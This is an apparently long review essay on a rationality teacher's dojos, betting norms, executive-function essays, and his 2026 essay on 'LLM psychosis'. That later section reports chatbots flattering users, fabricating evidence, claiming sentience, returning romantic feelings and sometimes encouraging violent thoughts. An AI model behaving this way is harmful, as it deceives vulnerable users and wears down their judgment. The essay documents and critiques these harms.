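**Responsibility** means accepting that beliefs and actions have consequences, and going out of your way to learn from them. Sasi applies it to small things as well as the large ones the community discusses as "heroic responsibility". The exercise is betting. If someone says there's a 70% chance that AI will make coherent feature-length films by the end of the year, someone else should ask, "Wanna bet?" A person who means it should be about equally willing to risk $70 to win $30 by betting that it will happen, or risk $30 to win $70 by betting that it won't. They also have to agree on what counts as coherent,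 which often shows how vague the prediction was. The stake can be reputation instead of money, as long as losing it would hurt.

Sasi thinks this one norm does more good than a hundred blog posts about Bayes' theorem, and that rationalist culture would be dead without it. Predictions made at 70% confidence should fail three times in ten, so people can honestly explain away a lost bet, though Sasi says nobody can. Only a long run of bets shows whether someone's confidence is justified. Another of his exercises, logging how long projects take against how long you expected, builds that kind of record with less effort.

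He suspects the list is missing at least one generator, perhaps "Lawfulness", which would help people stay consistent with themselves and cooperate with others over time. One reader was glad the list included aliveness and boggling, which they had thought of as almost separate from the usual rationalist interest in betting and evidence.

### Does it work?

Sasi reports no follow-up of the people who attended his dojos. He doesn't say how many still paraphrase or bet, or whether their bugs lists got shorter. This is surprising because the programme teaches people to log predictions and examine results. He could have bet on how many WARP 2025 participants would still use an exercise six months later, and then asked them.

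Even a good result would have been hard to interpret. The participants were alumni who had liked camp enough to come back. The dojo also gave them more time on each subject while teaching generators instead of a series of techniques, so if they remembered more, the extra time alone might explain it.

Participants' accounts of the older formats are mostly positive. Chen, in *Things SPARC*, credits the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly uses, which suggests he didn't forget most of what he learned. But he attended in 2013 and 2014, returned as a counsellor in 2015, and warns that the camp has changed direction substantially since then. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant who had flown in from Australia felt they had gained at least two of the last four skills they were after, but thought the trip might still not have been worth the time. They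 planned to review the skills every week and apply them to real problems, which is an easier way to prevent forgetting than a ten-day dojo and could easily be combined with one.

SPARC also cites alumni who have founded valuable companies and published notable research, but a camp that admits Olympiad contestants would have alumni like that even if its teaching had no effect.

In the mid-2010s, CFAR surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and they reported improvements on several measures, including life satisfaction. The survey had no comparison group, so some participants might have improved anyway, and people who have paid for a workshop have a reason to think it helped.

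The best evidence that people can learn to reason better comes from research outside the rationality camps. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probability. Their forecasts over the following year were 6 to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, and the advantage appeared in each of four years. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that one session with a training game reduced several common biases, and that much of the benefit remained two or three months later. The game, which let players practise and gave them personal feedback, worked better than an instructional video.

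These results favour practice with quick feedback, the soundest part of Sasi's design, and especially betting. They count against his view that an hour is too short to achieve much, although the forecasters kept making predictions and receiving scores for months afterwards. Neither project tested boggling, Focusing or whether a general disposition carries over from one kind of problem to another. Psychologists have looked for such transfer for more than a century and have usually found less of it than teachers hoped. Sasi makes a related point in his avalanche class, where he says that critical thinking doesn't help people who know too little about a subject to become suspicious, and tells them to learn plenty of facts as well.

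## Essays on motivation, preferences and AI

After Rethink Wellbeing took over Off Road, his project for struggling EA students, Sasi kept studying executive function and wrote a series of essays about it. *Procedural Executive Function* (PEF) breaks acting on a goal into steps, so that someone who is stuck can find the failing step and work on it. It starts with whether you really want to do what you say you want to do. Sasi thinks motivation always comes from wanting or needing something, and that our brains barely register many of the needs of modern life because they evolved for different ones.

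Planning, prioritising and starting the task come next, followed by self-monitoring, impulse control and emotional control, and finally organisation, working memory and flexible thinking. Trouble with the first three of these mostly keeps people from starting, trouble with the last three mostly makes them stop, and trouble with the middle three can do either.

### A stalled task, step by step

Suppose Marta promised in January to turn her late grandfather's recipe cards into a booklet for a family reunion in June, and by April she hasn't typed a word. She asks herself whether she wants the booklet or only wants to have kept her promise, and finds that she does want the booklet. But her plan is just the word "recipes" on a to-do list, so she replaces it with "ring Aunt Rosa and ask for the box". To make time, she gives up her Sunday ironing, which has no deadline, unlike the printing. She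 still doesn't start, because she pictures her grandfather's terrible handwriting and expects to fail, so she decides to type only the most legible card.

Once she starts, she notices that she picks up her phone whenever a card gives no quantities, so she leaves the phone in the kitchen. That helps until she reaches the card for the soup he made when she was ill, and has to stop because she is crying. She asks a cousin to sit with her for the next batch. She sorts the cards into envelopes and lists the relatives who might know a missing quantity. Reading the handwriting, converting ounces and typing is too much to keep in her head at once, so she tapes a conversion table to the desk. One card is illegible, and she prints a photograph of it instead.

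Sasi's approach is appealing because most productivity advice works for people with a different problem. A better to-do list would not have helped with the crying, and the cousin would not have helped with the ounces.

He is especially good on distraction. Sometimes it comes from outside, but he suspects that more often people don't know what to do next, or expect to dislike it, and so turn to something easier. Marta's phone is a distraction of this second kind, so the list of relatives may help her more than putting the phone away did. Much of his practical advice is familiar, such as taking small steps and working in 25-minute sessions, but he is relaxed about how people apply it. He sometimes plays one song on a loop for hours, and he considers a room with lava lamps and a cat a good office if it works.

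Sasi admits that the steps blur on close inspection. Writing an essay means repeatedly starting the next sentence, so a problem that stops someone halfway is often the same one that would have kept them from beginning. His neuroscience is also shaky in places, though little of his advice depends on it. In describing the two best-known language disorders, he links jumbled "word salad" with damage to Broca's area and speech limited to a few words with Wernicke's aphasia, but it is usually the other way round.

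Nobody seems to have published outcome data on PEF. Off Road's survey measured interest in help, not whether the help worked. Other research supports some of the individual tips. In many experiments by Peter Gollwitzer and other psychologists, people who decided exactly when and where they would act followed through more often. The diagnosis is untested, and testing it would require comparing people who look for their own failing step with people who simply get all the usual tips.

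### Can a want be irrational?

PEF's opening question depends on people being able to tell what they want. Sasi argues that they can in *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* (2024), an essay he signed Daystar Eld. He had met many people whose partners, friends or, most often, parents had shamed them out of their preferences by calling them stupid. He especially disliked hearing "irrational" used this way.

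His main example is an imaginary couple, Ash and Bryce, who pass an ice cream shop after dinner. Ash wants to stop for some. Bryce explains that ice cream is a "superstimulus" of sugar and dairy, that it might shorten Ash's life, and that the money could buy malaria nets. Ash still wants it, and Bryce says that's stupid. Most people would recognise this as a bad way to talk to someone you love. Sasi thinks that if Bryce had said "irrational" instead, people who pride themselves on their rationality would start to doubt themselves.

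Sasi argues that wants needn't be rational. Beliefs can be false and plans can defeat a person's other goals, but a want is just something a person feels, like hunger. Wanting your partner to wash the dishes sometimes is neither rational nor irrational, even if they earn five times as much as you and their time is "worth more". But if you insist that a partner who won't wash dishes doesn't love you, you have added a belief that may well be wrong. Sasi thinks anyone who calls your behaviour irrational should first show that they understand your goals, and then that they know something you don't about whether you'll achieve them.

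He applies the same reasoning to hurt feelings. People who are repeatedly and needlessly blunt sometimes tell the other person that a rational listener wouldn't mind, or take the pain as proof that they said something true. Sasi replies that a false accusation from a friend hurts too. He doesn't object to harsh honesty when someone has asked for it. He also thinks people don't have to explain a preference for it to count, though others may reasonably find it harder to cooperate with them if they can't.

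Several readers of *You are not too irrational to know your preferences* doubted that wants can be separated so neatly from beliefs. One gave the example of a smoker who wants another cigarette. This reader argued that the smoker can't be mistaken about liking the feel of smoking, but that the craving also contains a prediction that the cigarette will be good to have, which contradicts everything the smoker knows. Another reader replied that the prediction may be correct about the next few minutes. Sasi describes wants as forms of predicted pain and pleasure, and predictions can be wrong. In a footnote he allows that the beliefs behind a want may be false, but maintains that the want "just is what it is".

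David Hume took nearly the same position in 1739. He wrote that when a desire rests on a mistake, it is strictly speaking the judgment that is unreasonable, not the desire. The philosopher Derek Parfit later challenged this position by imagining a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, yet it is very hard not to call his preference irrational. Sasi considers someone who would leave an otherwise wonderful partner over the dishes unusual, and he would presumably say the same of this man's preference.

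One reader replaced the ice cream with methamphetamine, which makes Bryce look like a hero. Sasi replied that Ash would be far more irrational to take meth, because the reasons against it are far stronger, but that wanting it is a separate matter. His answer is consistent, but it reduces the thesis to a good rule about how to treat people, which is much smaller than the thesis first appears. Most arguments about preferences are about whether to act on them, and Sasi lets Bryce argue about that. Even the dialogue is about whether to buy ice cream, as other readers noticed.

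A reader asked Sasi what he would say to a 13-year-old who had stopped doing schoolwork because they disliked it. Sasi said he would first accept the dislike as reasonable, then ask what the child thought school was for and what would happen without it. Another reader recalled refusing schoolwork at 15 and being threatened with force and sent to psychiatrists. It turned out that the school had moved its start from 8:10 to 7:40 and the student couldn't fall asleep any earlier, which Sasi's questions might have revealed.

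He pursues this interest in a series of posts, *Epistemology of Romance*, which argues that people learn about love from media, family, religion or culture, and friends, none of which aims mainly at the truth. At workshops he introduces the subject by asking someone to summarise *The Notebook*, a much-loved romantic film.

### How a chatbot might wear down judgment

In a 2026 essay, Sasi discusses "LLM psychosis", an informal label for losing touch with reality through long conversations with a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM). He begins with three people who could have lost touch with reality without AI: a restaurant manager who thinks he is about to unify physics, a founder endlessly refining a hopeless start-up, and a woman sending money to an online boyfriend she has never met. They don't hear voices and they mostly function, but evidence no longer changes their minds.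 Sasi thinks chatbots can have the same effect on people with no history of mental illness.

Sasi's test for illness is dysfunction, meaning real harm to the person or to others. Odd beliefs, heavy chatbot use or even love for a chatbot don't meet that test by themselves. The dysfunction he suspects is a measurable loss of the ability to update on contrary evidence, so severe that the person can't stay in touch with shared reality.

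Sasi's explanation starts with the chatbot taking up the user's own idea in the user's vocabulary, whereas a conspiracy video makes the same argument to every viewer. The chatbot supplies supporting evidence, some of it fabricated, and works in whatever the user adds, so the theory feels like a joint discovery. If the user objects, it often concedes just enough to reassure them. His closest human comparison is a bad therapist who validates everything, but a client sees that therapist for a few hours a week at most, while the chatbot is available at any hour. Users can ask for criticism, and some newer models give it fairly well, but the people who need it most are the least likely to ask.

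A cult leader lets followers feel they are among the special few who see the truth, while a chatbot's user can feel like the one person discovering it. A cult's doctrine also puts many people off, but Sasi thinks a chatbot will feed whatever delusion its user is prone to. A reader who had studied chatbot "personas" that get users to spread them objected that the resulting beliefs should then vary more, when in fact the same themes, such as AI sentience and harmony, keep coming up. Sasi replied that the models are similar to one another, and that the people who post about them online may be too.

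Sasi's most detailed case is a childhood friend who runs a business and inspects bridges. The friend and an AI he called Lux had set out to unify Newton, Einstein and quantum physics over "nearly 5000 pages" of conversation. The friend thought he was being careful because he'd had Lux check for errors hundreds of times and it always admitted its mistakes. Sasi tried to show him what was wrong with his methods and only partly succeeded. A reader suggested a better check than having Lux review its own work. The theory would go to a new chatbot, without revealing whose it was, and be presented as the work of someone the user doubts.

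Sasi doesn't much like the word "psychosis" either. He prefers *folie à machine*, after *folie à deux*, an old term for a delusion that one person passes to another. He also sees value in these conversations. People have told him that chatbots helped them with emotional problems they had struggled to identify in therapy, and he worries that the responsiveness behind such insights may be inseparable from the danger. He used LLMs to outline and edit the essay. One reader thought a passage sounded machine-written and asked him not to use "the superpersuader" to warn people about it, but Sasi said he had written that part himself.

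### The sceptics and the chat logs

Sasi answers a sceptic, DeepFates, who thinks the label lumps together unrelated things and makes it harder to notice new experiences that aren't illnesses. DeepFates proposed tracking emergency-room visits related to schizophrenia. Sasi thinks this is the wrong measure, because people who write to professors about their theory of everything don't go to hospital. He may be right, but he doesn't yet have the alternative measure he needs. He suggests following matched groups of heavy and light users over time, or at least surveying therapists about their caseloads.

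A psychiatry resident who had written sceptically about the subject took it more seriously after reading the essay, but still didn't consider it "a big deal" today. The resident suggested an existing term, "over-valued idea", for a belief that someone holds deeply and out of proportion to the evidence, but with some willingness to concede a point. By contrast, a man with a true delusion that his tooth contains a government tracker won't change his mind even if you pull the tooth and smash it open. The term fits Sasi's friend rather well, since he did make some concessions, but it fits the essay's argument less well, because people have always had over-valued ideas and Sasi believes chatbots produce them more readily.

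Another reader thought most of the examples dated from the period of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model notorious for flattery, and said that newer models flatter less. Sasi grants in the essay that some newer paid models push back better, but he thinks models still flatter by default and tend to return to it in long conversations. He doesn't say which model his friend used. If the reader is right, new cases should become rarer as people move to newer models, and a survey of therapists could show that.

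The best evidence Sasi cites is a study by Moore and colleagues (2026), who analysed 391,000 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All 19 users assumed the chatbot was sentient, and nearly all expressed romantic interest in it. When users showed romantic feelings, chatbots became more than seven times as likely to return them within a few messages, and almost four times as likely to say or imply that they were sentient. Conversations with romantic or delusional content lasted more than twice as long. When a user admitted to thoughts of violence, the chatbot encouraged them or offered help about a third of the time.

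These figures are alarming, and they support Sasi's account of how such conversations work. As he acknowledges, they don't show how often such conversations happen, because the researchers chose people who had already come to harm. He claims more than the data support when he says the patterns are hard to reconcile with the idea that these people would have had problems anyway. A lonely person already losing touch with reality might well produce the same logs. The study also examined only messages, while Sasi's central claim is that people become less able to change their minds. Testing that would require measuring this ability before and after the conversations.

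Belief in sentience also shouldn't count as a symptom on its own. Sasi treated it as one until a reader pointed out that many experts take the possibility seriously, and he agreed to edit the essay. He still thinks it is somewhat more accurate to presume that current chatbots aren't sentient, because so much of their apparent sentience depends on the user's prompts.

Sasi can't tell whether chatbots make more people vulnerable or only reach people whom YouTube and cults had missed, but he is worried either way. He argues that if models built to be honest can do this by accident, a model that a company or government tuned to persuade would do it far better.

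### Living with the fear of catastrophe

Sasi's concern about AI extends beyond chatbots to systems smarter than people. He thinks nobody has a plan for making such systems do what people intend, and he finds most of the reassuring counterarguments unconvincing. He isn't a technical person, though, and admits that he is partly "borrowing knowledge" about how such a system could end the world. He suspects this is why the danger doesn't feel more vivid to him. It matters little to him emotionally whether the danger is five years away or a hundred, since somebody will have to solve the problem either way.

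Sasi recommends grieving to others and says he has done it himself, over work he may never finish. For further help, he suggests two LessWrong essays by Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba on ways to be okay.

If Sasi is right that burnout comes from responsibility without power, someone who takes heroic responsibility for the future of AI but can only sign petitions will burn out however few hours they spend on it. Research on work stress partly supports him. Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that heavy demands do the most damage when people have little control over their work, and many later studies have linked both heavy demands and low control to strain. But workload is one of the better predictors of exhaustion, so people with plenty of power can still exhaust themselves by doing too much.

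Sasi points to the leaders of EA organisations as evidence that people can take these ideas seriously and live well. He says that most of them have or want children, and that they don't live in self-denial. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who burned out are less likely to be running an organisation, and leaders have more of the power that he thinks protects people. He suggests that people who want to help with AI do technical research, philosophy or politics, or explain the problem to the public, and warns them that "it's going to feel like work".
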